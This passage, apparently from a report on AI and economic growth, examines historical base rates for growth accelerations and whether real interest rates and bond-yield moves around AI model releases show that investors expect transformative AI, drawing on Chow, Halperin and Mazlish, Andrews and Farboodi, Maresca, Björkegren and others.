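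On Roodman's figures, starting the count a million years ago instead of in 10,000 BCE cuts the chance per calendar year to almost nothing but lowers the estimate from doublings only from 15% to 12%. Doublings are therefore the safer unit for anyone who wants to use the whole record.

The harder question is whether the whole record is relevant. If Davidson is right that extra output stopped leading to more people and more ideas once birth rates fell, doublings since then differ in kind from earlier ones, and the old base rate no longer applies unless AI workers restore the link. The choice of reference class therefore depends partly on whether AI can replace human labour, which is what the two sides disagree about. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds it unclear whether to follow the long trend or the recent one.

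A forecaster can still make it harder to pick a convenient answer by defining the event and justifying the unit before doing the arithmetic, and by publishing the results for the reference classes they rejected. The count should also include slowdowns, since a change in the growth rate need not be an increase. On Roodman's figures, growth fell in the first millennium and again after 1973.

Anyone who cannot settle on one class can average over several, with weights that reflect how relevant each seems. Giving half the weight to doublings and a quarter to each of the others, with 14% for the American record, produces

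0.5 × 15% + 0.25 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 14% = 11%

Giving half the weight to calendar years instead lowers the average to about 8%. Counting the American record as zero lowers the two averages to about 8% and 4%. The averages therefore range from 4% to 11%, which is much narrower than zero to 15%, and readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own. Doublings deserve the most weight of the three because they have the best rationale and depend least on the starting date, but the lack of any acceleration since 1973 is a reason to lower the result slightly.

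Forecasts should be combined by averaging probabilities, not future output. Someone who gives 30% growth a 10% chance and 2% growth a 90% chance would calculate an average economy 72 times its present size in 25 years, although neither outcome is anywhere near that. Roodman's model is an extreme case because it allows infinite output. Giving it even a small weight alongside a conventional forecast makes expected output infinite, as he pointed out in the discussion with Garfinkel.

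## The case from interest rates: markets do not expect a transformation

When forecasters use history to estimate the odds of another acceleration, the result depends heavily on which past cases they count. Bond yields provide a check that doesn't require choosing past cases. In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued from bond yields that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy within the next 30 to 50 years.

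Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that transformative AI would either make people much richer or kill them, and that the prospect of either should raise real interest rates today. They first published the argument as an online post, then derived it formally in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). By the time of Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), the paper had its present title, "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates". The core argument is the same in the latest version, which dates from June 2026.

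### Why people who expect to be rich or dead save less

Suppose a woman who earns $50,000 learns that she will earn $500,000 next year. An extra $1,000 would help her far more now than it would then, so she stops saving and may try to borrow. Economists call this consumption smoothing. If she learns instead that she will probably die next year, and has nobody to leave money to, she also has little reason to save.

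One person can act on such news without affecting interest rates, but a whole country cannot, because every borrower needs a lender and this year's output is limited. If everyone wants to borrow at once, they bid up the interest rate until enough people are willing to lend.

The evidence on how the risk of death affects saving and investment comes from studies of individuals. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. They also cite a study of Huntington's disease, which found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner, but they are not direct evidence about interest rates. There is no record of how the risk of human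 extinction has changed over time, so economists can't compare it with bond yields.

### The formula, step by step

Suppose a lender gives up one unit of consumption now and gets back *e*^*r* units in a year, where *r* is the real interest rate. Three things reduce what the repayment is worth to her today:

- She is impatient, and values anything a year away at only *e*^(−ρ) of its value now.
- She may not be alive. If δ is the yearly chance of extinction, she survives with probability *e*^(−δ).
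- She may be richer. If her consumption grows at the rate *g*, an extra unit is worth only *e*^(−γ*g*) as much to her as it is now.

The number γ measures how strongly a person dislikes uneven consumption. If her consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when γ = 1 and a quarter as much when γ = 2.

If the repayment is worth more to her than the unit she gives up, she lends more, and if it is worth less, she borrows. The interest rate settles where the two are equal, so that 1 = *e*^(*r* − ρ − δ − γ*g*), or

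*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, usually with the risk of death included in ρ. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, gives 31%. The inflation-linked yields that Chow and colleagues examined had never exceeded 5%.

So far, people know how fast their consumption will grow. If they don't, and σ is the standard deviation of growth, the formula gains a term:

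*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g* − ½γ²σ²

The new term is negative because an extra dollar helps most when people are poor. If possible outcomes become more spread out, savings gain more value in the bad outcomes than they lose in the good ones. People therefore save more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate.

At γ = 1, a standard deviation of 2 percentage points lowers the rate by 0.02 points, and one of 20 points lowers it by 2 points. Canceling the whole 28-point rise in the example would require a standard deviation of about 75 points. The term grows with the square of γ, so it matters more if people strongly dislike uneven consumption.

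*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) distinguishes extinction from a disaster that people survive, which would push interest rates down. If AI ruined most people but the US government still paid its debts, a Treasury bond would be especially valuable to the survivors. The argument about death therefore applies to extinction but not to every AI catastrophe.

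### What a 30-year bond would yield

A long bond's yield is roughly the average of the yearly rates that investors expect over its life. If everyone knew that 30% growth would begin in year 15, a 30-year bond would earn 3% a year for the first half of its life and 31% for the second:

(15 × 3% + 15 × 31%) / 30 = 17%

An inflation-protected promise of $100 in 30 years would be worth about 61 cents today, compared with $41 if growth stayed at 2%. A 20-year bond would yield 10%, but a 10-year bond would still yield only 3%.

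Nobody knows when faster growth will begin, if it does, and a chance of it raises yields much less than certainty does. Suppose investors think it equally likely that 30% growth will begin in year 15 and that it will never come. The bond is then worth the average of 61 cents and $41, or about $21. Its yield is 5.3%, which is much closer to the 3% it would be if investors were sure 30% growth would never come than to the 17% it would be if they were sure it would. A low yield is therefore stronger evidence against investors being nearly certain of rapid growth than against their seeing a moderate chance of it.

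### A yearly chance that the bond becomes worthless

Investors may have no date in mind, and think only that each year carries some chance *h* of an event that would make a bond worthless to its holder. Andrews and Farboodi describe this with the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state. The price of a safe bond is the average of this value over all the states in which the bond might pay out. The value is zero after extinction, because nobody is left to spend the money, and also if AI makes everyone so rich that they already have all they could want.

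If a bond would otherwise yield *r*₀, a promise of one unit in *t* years is worth *e*^(−*r*₀*t*) multiplied by the chance that no such event has happened by then, which is *e*^(−*ht*). The price is

*e*^(−*r*₀*t*) × *e*^(−*ht*) = *e*^(−(*r*₀ + *h*)*t*)

so the yield is *r*₀ + *h*, whatever the maturity. At *h* = 2%, a 3% yield becomes 5%. The chance of no event is 82% over ten years and 55% over thirty. A ten-year promise of $100 drops from $74 to $61 and a thirty-year one from $41 to $22, in the same proportions.

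This result explains most of what Chow and colleagues found when they put published forecasts into a fuller model in their 2023 post. Their main forecast came from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI about a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and an 85% chance of raising growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The last column below shows the average yearly chance of arrival over thirty years, calculated from each forecast.

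| Forecast of transformative AI, as of early 2023 | Rise in the 30-year real rate in the model, percentage points | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 | 12.9% |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 | 6.7% |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 | 3.3% |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 | 0.6% |

The two columns nearly match because 30% growth would reduce the value of a bond's payments almost as much as extinction would. At γ = 1, each year of such growth cuts the value of an extra dollar by about a quarter, so after ten years it is worth less than a tenth as much. Raising the assumed chance that AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% therefore raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. People who disagree about whether advanced AI would be good or bad can thus use the same test, but a high yield could not settle their disagreement.

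The model is not precise enough to test every row. With no chance of transformative AI, it gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%, while the actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's simplicity and look only at how far each forecast raises the rate. But a model that misses the level by more than a percentage point can't reliably detect a rise of half a point. The model provides much stronger evidence against the first two rows, which would have pushed rates far above anything in the data. The evidence against Cotra's forecast is less clear, though it still raised the rate by 2.1 points after Chow and colleagues added a 20% chance of permanent stagnation by 2053.

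### Why bonds are better evidence than shares

In an appendix to their post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give four reasons for looking at bonds rather than share prices. Share prices may seem the more natural choice, since investors who expect AI to succeed would presumably buy AI companies.

The main argument for using bond yields rather than share prices to measure investors' expectations is that extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of AI lowers share prices while hope for it raises them. An unchanged share price could mean that investors expect nothing, or that their hopes and fears cancel out. Bond yields rise whether investors are hopeful or afraid.

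Even if all goes well, AI companies might fail to keep the profits. When the paper was written, OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns. A government might also take over a company that built something so powerful. Choosing which shares to buy is difficult too, because the company that succeeds may not be listed on a stock exchange, as OpenAI was not at the time.

The last reason is that faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate used to discount them. Take a share whose dividends grow at the same rate *g* as the economy, and ignore risk. Its price is the dividend divided by *r* − *g*. Replacing *r* with ρ + γ*g* gives

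price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + (γ − 1)*g*)

At γ = 1, growth has no effect on the price. At γ = 2, with ρ still at 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% cuts the price from 33 times the dividend to about 3 times. Below γ = 1, faster growth raises the price. Chow and colleagues cite the economist John Cochrane, who argues that the evidence favours the case in which faster growth lowers share prices.

A reader replied below the appendix that chip makers' shares could still be informative if compared with the rest of the stock market. This answers the discounting problem well, because a higher interest rate lowers all share prices. But the comparison doesn't account for the possibility of extinction, and chip makers can become very profitable even in an economy that grows by 3%.

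A safe bond's payment is fixed, so Andrews and Farboodi use bonds to isolate changes in how much investors value money in the future.

### Two conclusions and two trades

Chow and colleagues conclude from low real rates that either transformative AI will probably arrive later than its believers think, or investors are wrong and long-term bonds are far too expensive. They favour the first reading because investors have strong incentives to find out what bonds are worth, which is the reasoning behind the efficient market hypothesis.

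They also acknowledge a difficulty that the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970: any test of whether prices are right also tests the model used to define the right price. Low rates could therefore mean that the formula is wrong. Chow and colleagues found that it holds, with adjustments, in several standard families of models, but they list exceptions, such as an economy where new products keep extra money just as valuable to people as they get richer. In a more recent model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises sharply.

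They argue that someone who trusts the formula and still expects AI soon should bet against long-term bonds. The usual way is to borrow bonds, sell them and buy them back after the price drops. They estimated that a three-point rise in real rates would cut the price of a fund of long inflation-protected bonds by 60%. That is a straight-line approximation, and with compounding the drop is about 45%. They put the amount at stake across all Treasury bonds of more than ten years at about $1 trillion.

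This trade pays only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. Yields might fall first and force the trader to exit at a loss, or AI might kill everyone before bond prices react. Chow and colleagues think that anyone who refuses the trade because of the extinction risk must believe both that the catastrophe would be very sudden and that investors have little foresight.

Their other suggestion is to borrow now and spend the money, for example on making AI safer. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year and can borrow $10 for a year at no interest. Her expected repayment is $5. She would break even at an interest rate of 100%, because she would owe $20 with a 50% chance of having to pay it. By the same logic, someone who would normally accept a real rate of 3%, but sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, should be willing to borrow at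 almost 10%.

Borrowing works even if bond prices never adjust, so it avoids the main risk of betting against bonds. But households and charities pay higher interest rates than the US government does, and they still owe the money if the forecast is wrong.

### Halperin's view in 2026

Basil Halperin, now at the University of Virginia, described the argument more cautiously in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March. He put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably explained the rise since the pandemic, though borrowing by AI companies was probably pushing rates up as well.

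He called the argument "a simple gut check". He thought growth of 30%, or even 10%, would certainly raise interest rates a lot, but that it would be hard to tell from rates whether investors expected 5% growth instead of 2% or 3%. He took the bond market as evidence against a transformation in the next five or ten years, and perhaps the next twenty, but still thought a rapid acceleration was possible later. The check is therefore compatible with most of the growth that the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect, even if AI progresses rapidly.

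In another interview, *Basil Halperin*, Benzell and Fradkin pressed Halperin on how a rise in real rates would change his forecast. He said that a rise of one more percentage point would surprise and interest him, but declined to turn it into a probability. He put the chance of something extreme from AI before 2030 at 10% to 15%, and the chance of transformative AI arriving between 2035 and 2050 at 50% to 80%.

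Even the low end of those odds adds up to a 60% chance by 2050. By the yearly-chance rule, that should add about three percentage points to a 30-year yield, so investors who shared Halperin's beliefs would demand far more than the 2.6% he quoted to Benzell and Fradkin. He said that his forecast relies more on research into AI and its economics than on the bond market, and that he pays only enough into his pension to get his employer's matching contribution.

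## Whether faster growth would raise interest rates

The bond-market argument assumes that if people expect much faster growth, real interest rates should rise today. Economists who have tested this against past data have reached different conclusions. Since 2025, several economists have also built models of AI in which rates either rise much further than the simple formula implies or fall.

### The link in past data

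In their January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reported that real interest rates had historically been correlated with later growth. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they compare countries and find that medium-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out to be faster. Other economists have found a weak or negative relationship. Andrews and Farboodi cite five such studies, including one by James Hamilton and colleagues (2016) and one by Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing (2024). They point out that this earlier work used shorter-term interest rates, other measures of inflation, or both.

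The maturity of the interest rate matters because central banks control short-term rates. Hamilton and colleagues studied the real federal funds rate, the inflation-adjusted rate US banks charge each other for overnight loans. Suppose a central bank cuts its short-term rate to 1% in a recession, when forecasters expect 4% growth in the recovery, and raises it to 5% in a boom, when they expect growth to slow to 1%. Data from those two periods would suggest that faster expected growth goes with lower rates. The yield on a ten-year bond is less affected because it averages over the recession and the recovery.

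The measure of inflation can mislead in a similar way. Chow and colleagues use inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation, but researchers who lack these often use past inflation. If a bond yields 8% and lenders expect inflation of 4%, they expect a real return of 4%. But if inflation was 9% last year, a researcher using past inflation would calculate a real rate of −1%. If the economy then recovers strongly, the data will show fast growth following a negative real rate that no lender expected.

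Rogoff and colleagues used long-term rates, so short maturities cannot explain their result. Their series begins in 1311, long before anyone surveyed inflation expectations. Real rates drifted down over those centuries, while growth eventually rose. But lending may also have become much safer. A medieval king's creditors had reason to demand a high return even if they expected no growth.

Chow and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to modern bonds because they measure something close to the real return lenders expect. If anything, comparing countries may understate the effect of worldwide growth. A fast-growing country can borrow abroad, which keeps its interest rate near other countries' rates, but the world as a whole has no outside lender to borrow from.

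But none of these data include growth near 30%, and most of the growth they do include raised ordinary people's pay. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, a note from the bond investment firm PIMCO, makes this point about pay in the late 1990s, when productivity growth and estimates of the long-run real rate rose together. AI that replaces workers might affect saving very differently.

### A race to own capital

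*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over all human work at an unknown date and productivity then grows by 30% a year. The wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Households that own more capital on that date control more AI labour, so everyone has a reason to buy capital beforehand.

Bond yields have to rise in this model because bonds, unlike machines, don't give their owners any AI labour. Suppose $100 of machines earns $3 a year, and there is a 5% chance that automation arrives within the year and gives the machines' owner extra income worth $150. If a dollar is worth as much after automation as before, that chance is worth $7.50. A bond would have to pay about 10.5% to match the machines' expected return.

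The size of the effect depends on λ, which measures how strongly wealth determines each household's share of AI labour. At λ = 0 the shares are equal, and the model works like Chow and colleagues' model with the risk of extinction removed. At λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and at λ = 4 it gets about 46% more. Maresca used Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, in which arrival in the next few years is more likely.

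| Forecast | λ | One-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.51% | 15.44% |

The race raises short-term rates the most. It at least triples the one-year rate, which would otherwise hardly react to the prospect of AI because growth will probably stay normal for another year.

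In Maresca's model, households at first save about 80% of the economy's output. Maresca calls this extreme and expects that limits on borrowing and differences of opinion would moderate it in practice. He also assumes the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can gain only at another's expense. If firms could keep building AI workers, as in the models of explosive growth, owning capital on the right date would matter less.

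The result also reverses if bonds count towards a household's share of AI labour. Households would then need no extra yield to hold bonds instead of capital. Under Maresca's equations, the bond yield would match the return on capital, which falls as people save more.

If investors were racing to own capital, they would accept low profits on firms' buildings and machines, so safe bonds would yield more than those assets earn. In the standard growth model, the two returns stay equal. A rise in bond yields without a gap between them would therefore point to ordinary growth expectations rather than such a race.

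### Growth that bond buyers do not share

A year later Maresca published a model in which AI lowers interest rates. According to the abstract posted on Marginal Revolution, growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% a year and the safe rate falls to near zero. Bonds of every maturity yield slightly less, even if firms adopt AI very quickly.

The two models differ in who can buy capital. In the 2025 model, every household starts with the same wealth and can compete to buy it. In the 2026 model, some people live on their wages and cannot buy shares. They "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", according to a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. Maresca describes his two papers as the ends of the range that theory allows.

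The simple formula can produce the same result if *g* stands for growth in the bond buyers' own consumption. With impatience of 1% and γ at 1, growth of 11% gives a real rate of 12%. But if bond buyers expect their consumption to shrink by 1% a year, the rate is zero, however fast the economy grows.

Shareholders in such an economy could borrow from workers at almost no interest and buy more shares, which would push the safe rate back up. The rate stays low only if something stops them, such as the risk of the shares or limits on borrowing. That makes the model harder to apply to US Treasury bonds, since many of the pension funds and wealthy families that hold these bonds also own shares.

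Maresca's model also implies that the *equity premium*, the extra return that investors expect from shares compared with safe bonds, grows from 6% to more than 20%. Nobody can observe this premium directly, but economists can estimate it from share prices and profit forecasts. Low bond yields with an ordinary equity premium would be evidence against his explanation.

Investors who own shares might still lose out. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) considers an event in which AI raises total output by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, so her consumption falls by 25%. The gains go to founders and others who hold private stakes in AI companies, which she can't buy. Listed AI shares do well in the same event, so she pays more for them as partial insurance. If the event has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares in the model cost about twice as much relative to their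 dividends as other shares. Chen designed the model, but AI agents wrote everything after the preface, including the analysis.

The model includes only shares, but Andrews and Farboodi point out that the same motive might raise bond prices. The effect would be large with Chen's γ of 4, which makes a dollar worth 3.2 times as much to someone whose consumption has dropped by a quarter. A 1% yearly chance of the event would therefore lower the one-year safe rate by about 2.4 percentage points. If the event were extinction instead, the same chance would raise the rate by about 1.1 points. The two effects would cancel if about 68% of such events ended in extinction.

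Yields fall in this calculation only because the investor loses more from a smaller share than she gains from higher output. If she kept more than two thirds of her former share, her consumption would rise, and so would the yield.

People accept a low average return on insurance, so if they buy AI shares as insurance, those shares should earn less over time than other shares of similar risk. Average returns are therefore better evidence of this motive than high prices, since investors who simply expect large profits would also pay more.

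### Owners who save most of their gains

AI might lower interest rates even if the people who lend money are the ones who gain from it. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, assumes that owners of capital value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer. Workers in his model own nothing and spend all their wages. As AI shifts income from workers to owners, total saving rises. Once the economy has settled, the real interest rate is

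*r* = ρ / (1 + θ*W*)

where *W* is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4%, the rate is 3.3% when θ*W* is 0.2 and 2% when θ*W* has grown to 1. If θ is zero, it stays at 4% however rich the owners become.

Andrews and Farboodi present this mechanism as one reason good news about AI might lower yields. In Caballero's July 2026 version, though, rates rise first, because firms need money to build and owners have to consume less to provide it. Rates fall only after the capital is in place. Reaching that point requires a period of excessive optimism about the returns to AI, and if investors lose that optimism too early, the economy goes back to where it started.

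Caballero's low interest rate applies to a settled economy that is richer than before but no longer growing, so it is weak evidence about rates during explosive growth. While the owners' consumption is growing, his equation adds its growth rate to the interest rate. At 30% growth, the owners' liking for wealth would have to lower rates by nearly 30 percentage points to keep them where they are.

Comparing bonds of different maturities is one way to test this account. If it is right, an expected AI boom should raise the interest rates implied for the next few years and lower those implied for distant years. The simple formula includes nothing that would lower the distant rates.

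Heavy investment in AI can also raise yields even if no one expects AI to transform the economy. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how borrowing for data centres adds to the supply of long-term debt that investors have to absorb. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) cites analysts who partly blamed AI investment when 30-year Treasury yields rose in May to their highest level since 2007. But firms unsure about AI may delay projects they can't reverse, and Andrews and Farboodi cite earlier work in which good news lowers interest rates for that reason.

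### Government debt that becomes safer

Treasury yields include some compensation for the risk that the government defaults or lets inflation reduce the value of its debt. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post by Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig, argues that faster growth would reduce this risk because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue over a decade, while mandatory spending, which includes public pensions and health insurance, would fall by only $43 billion.

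According to estimates in one post, growth 0.1 percentage points a year faster would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of federal debt. Nominal yields would fall by about 70 basis points if markets fully priced this in. The size of that fall is doubtful, since the post later gives 101 basis points for the same case.

In Kung and Paron's calculation, real interest rates still rise roughly one for one with growth, and Treasury yields fall only because lenders demand less compensation for risk. Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75% in March 2026. Even if all of that were compensation for risk, removing it would lower the yield by only 2.75 points, while growth of 30% would raise the safe rate by about 28 points. Lower compensation for risk could therefore easily mask the effect of a small rise in growth on yields, but not the effect of 30% growth.

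Congress would also have to keep most of the extra revenue. Kung and Paron note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s. Higher payments to people who lose their jobs to AI would have the same effect, and PIMCO notes that the argument leaves out these payments.

If Treasury bonds were becoming safer, insurance against a US default should get cheaper, and highly rated company bonds should yield more relative to Treasuries. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of either when AI companies released models that improved the outlook for AI progress. Their test is not decisive, because default insurance doesn't cover losses from inflation and these releases can also change how risky companies look.

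### Things that money cannot buy yet

In an objection posted on Marginal Revolution in January 2025, Nicholas Decker argues that faster growth could lower interest rates if it comes from better and entirely new goods rather than more of the same ones. If future goods are much better, a dollar may be worth more to people later even though they are richer, so they would save more. For example, someone who expects doctors to be able to add twenty healthy years to her life in 2045, at a high price, has a good reason to save for it.

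His argument requires that better goods make an *extra* dollar more valuable, not just that they make people better off. If every television improves at no extra cost, people enjoy their evenings more but have no new reason to save. A costly medical treatment could give people a reason to save, because some could afford it only that way.

The effect would also have to be very large to keep interest rates low during explosive growth. Suppose new goods raise the value of an extra dollar by *n* a year at any given level of spending, so that the formula becomes *r* = ρ + γ*g* − *n*. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 30% a year, *n* would have to be 28% to keep the rate at 3%. New products would have to make an extra dollar about 12 times as valuable every decade. At 5% growth, *n* would need to be only 3%, which is much easier to believe.

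Chow and colleagues give exceptions to the formula besides new goods, including models in which people judge their consumption against other people's or don't look far ahead.

If Decker is right, people would become more willing to wait for payoffs from every kind of asset. Yields on Treasuries and company bonds, and the returns investors require from shares, would all fall by similar amounts. In Maresca's 2026 model, the equity premium (the gap between the returns on shares and on safe bonds) widens enormously, so it could help distinguish between the two explanations.

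### Forecasts that still imply high yields

Extinction risk raises yields in the simple formula, and that effect isn't reversed when people own AI shares, fear for their jobs or look forward to new medicines. In Chen's model, a higher share of extinctions counteracts the demand for insurance. Yields would be high if investors saw a substantial yearly chance of extinction and little chance of being left poor.

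Explosive growth that most people share would also raise yields, unless new goods made people value extra money far more than they otherwise would. The competition for capital that Maresca describes would push rates even higher, and the workers he describes would no longer have a reason to hoard bonds. Saving by capital owners and safer government debt could offset only part of the rise.

A mixture of hopes and fears about AI is harder to detect in bond prices. An investor with a γ of 2 might think AI is equally likely to double her consumption or to cut it by a quarter. An extra dollar would be worth a quarter as much to her as it is today in the good case, and 1.8 times as much in the bad one. These values average about one, so she would pay about the same for a bond as someone who expected no change.

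Low yields are therefore weakest as evidence against growth that leaves most savers behind. Such growth is hard to dismiss, because the main argument for explosive growth is that AI will replace human labour. But at 30% annual growth, income from even a small stake in the economy soon exceeds the lost wages. Suppose a woman gets 90% of her income from work and 10% from shares whose payments grow as fast as the economy. If AI eliminates her wages, her income drops by 90%. It recovers in about nine years, and after thirty years it is 262 times what it was before. She might badly want a five-year bond, which would pay out while her income was still low, but she would have little use for a thirty-year one.

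At 11% growth, the rate in Maresca's 2026 model, the displaced worker's income would take 22 years to recover, so saving through a thirty-year bond would make much more sense. Low long-term yields are therefore compatible with very fast growth that displaces workers. They would be compatible with 30% growth starting soon only if the people who set bond prices expected to receive almost none of it.

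## What bond yields have done since ChatGPT

In theory, good news about AI could push interest rates up or down. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US government bond yields fell, on average, around the release of major AI models. Over the whole period since OpenAI released ChatGPT, however, real yields have risen a lot.

### Yields around 30 model releases

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and again over 30 days on either side. They started before the release because some outsiders see new models early. METR, for example, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

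Over the longer window, yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average at some maturities. They tended to start falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release and were still lower six weeks after it. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the decline.

Yields move for many other reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance alone would produce such falls. In their main test, they drew 5,000 sets of 30 random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and calculated the change in yields around each set. The p-value is roughly the share of these random sets with a change as extreme as the real one. A second test kept the real release dates but shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction.

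Testing a dozen bond yields makes it more likely that at least one will look unusual by chance. To correct for this, Andrews and Farboodi compared the largest change among the yields with the largest change in each placebo set.

| Releases and bonds | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, ten-year Treasury, uncorrected | below 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
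| All 30, ten-year TIPS, uncorrected | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| All 30, all maturities, corrected | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier AI forecasts, corrected | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later AI forecasts, corrected | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only one of the four corrected results for all 30 releases has a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Allowing for the choice between two windows would double that p-value to 0.078.

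The last two rows split the releases by how Metaculus forecasts of when "general" AI will arrive changed. To count as general, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where it moved earlier.

A result that is significant in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ, so Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether yields fell more when forecasts moved further forward. Yields did fall more over 15 days, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. The correlation over 30 days was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

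Yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases, although they should have if good news about AI lowers yields. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were still good news in other ways. They looked at a second Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The average probability rose by 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and by 1.3 points around the 17. This is weak evidence because the probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023, so almost all of the change comes from the earliest releases.

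### Turning the falls into beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the formula *r* = ρ + δ + γ*g* to convert the falls in yields into investors' beliefs. They used TIPS yields to calculate the interest rates investors were setting for years 11 to 20, by which time AI should have begun to affect growth. These rates fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points around releases, relative to other dates.

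If γ is 2, a fall in expected growth of 0.049 percentage points a year would explain the fall in yields. If growth expectations did not change, the yearly chance of either extinction or an economy so rich that nobody needs money must have fallen by 0.098 percentage points. Changes in uncertainty about growth seemed to matter little.

Added together, these small figures give implausible totals. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, so investors who expected 2% growth in 2022 would now expect about 0.5%. The other reading is even harder to believe. For the yearly chance to fall by 2.93 points, it must have started at least that high, which would have added about 2.93 points to real yields in 2022. The 30-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of that year, which would leave −1.3% for everything else. News between releases may have reversed the changes, but in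 that case the falls are little guide to what investors believe now.

Extinction would make an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS of the same maturity equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same percentage. Around the releases, long Treasuries gained more than TIPS. The statistical evidence for this gap is marginal, but the gap suggests that investors also changed their minds about something else, perhaps inflation.

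Andrews and Farboodi accept that their estimates are surprisingly large and point to models in which good news about AI lowers yields without lowering expected growth. Kung and Paron also doubt that investors were becoming less optimistic about growth.

### Opposite reactions to open and closed models

All 30 releases were of closed models, whose developers don't release the *weights* (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone can download an open model's weights and run or modify the model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones.

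| Bond | Change around closed releases, basis points | Change around open releases, basis points | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year Treasury | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| 30-year TIPS | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

Across all 47 releases, Björkegren found an average effect on yields close to zero. His firmest result was the difference in effect between open and closed models (p < 0.01 for Treasuries). The rise in yields around open releases was less certain (p = 0.04 to 0.08), and in some of his other tests he could not distinguish it from the ordinary trend.

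Björkegren's finding makes it harder to argue that investors were reacting to AI progress itself, because open and closed models use similar technology. Investors might care more about who gains from AI. Björkegren suggests that open models could lead a wider range of firms to borrow and invest, which would raise interest rates. He also accepts that release dates may simply have coincided with other news.

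The two studies disagree about whether the response of yields depends on how forecasts change. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. His sample mixes open and closed models, which could hide such a difference if yields respond to them in opposite ways. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 release dates from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open, yields still fell around releases where the forecast date moved earlier, but the result was less significant.

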